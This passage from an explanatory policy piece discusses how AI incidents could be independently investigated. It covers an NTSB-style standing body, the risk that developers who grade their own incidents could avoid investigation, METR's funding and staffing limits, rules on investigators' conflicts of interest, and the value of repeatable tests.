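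A permanent body would suit repeated incidents better. Some critics of the August report want the law to require an outside investigation, with access like the NTSB's, whenever an incident passes a set level of severity. Ortega's proposal would have a government agency find the cause. Neither idea would work if the developer alone graded the incident's severity, because it could avoid an investigation by choosing a lower grade. The investigating body would need the power to open a case itself, perhaps after a victim complains.

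### Who could do the work?

A law can create an investigating body before there are enough trained people to staff it. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from within METR that it and other independent organizations were "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They were struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments requested.

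Money is now less of an obstacle, at least for METR. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for investigating incidents. But its website lists only 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and a team of six is now working inside Anthropic. METR has the Anthropic and UK incidents to review as well as its own research to do.

The shortage of qualified investigators makes independence harder to achieve. People who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them have often worked at a developer or have friends at one. If a public board excluded everyone with such ties, it might have nobody left who could do the job. It could instead require investigators to disclose their ties, and bar them from cases that involve a former employer or a close friend.

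Access won't help investigators much without expertise. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic, arguing that evaluators' skill and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also make it easier to use investigators who aren't fully independent, because a second team could run the same test and check the result.
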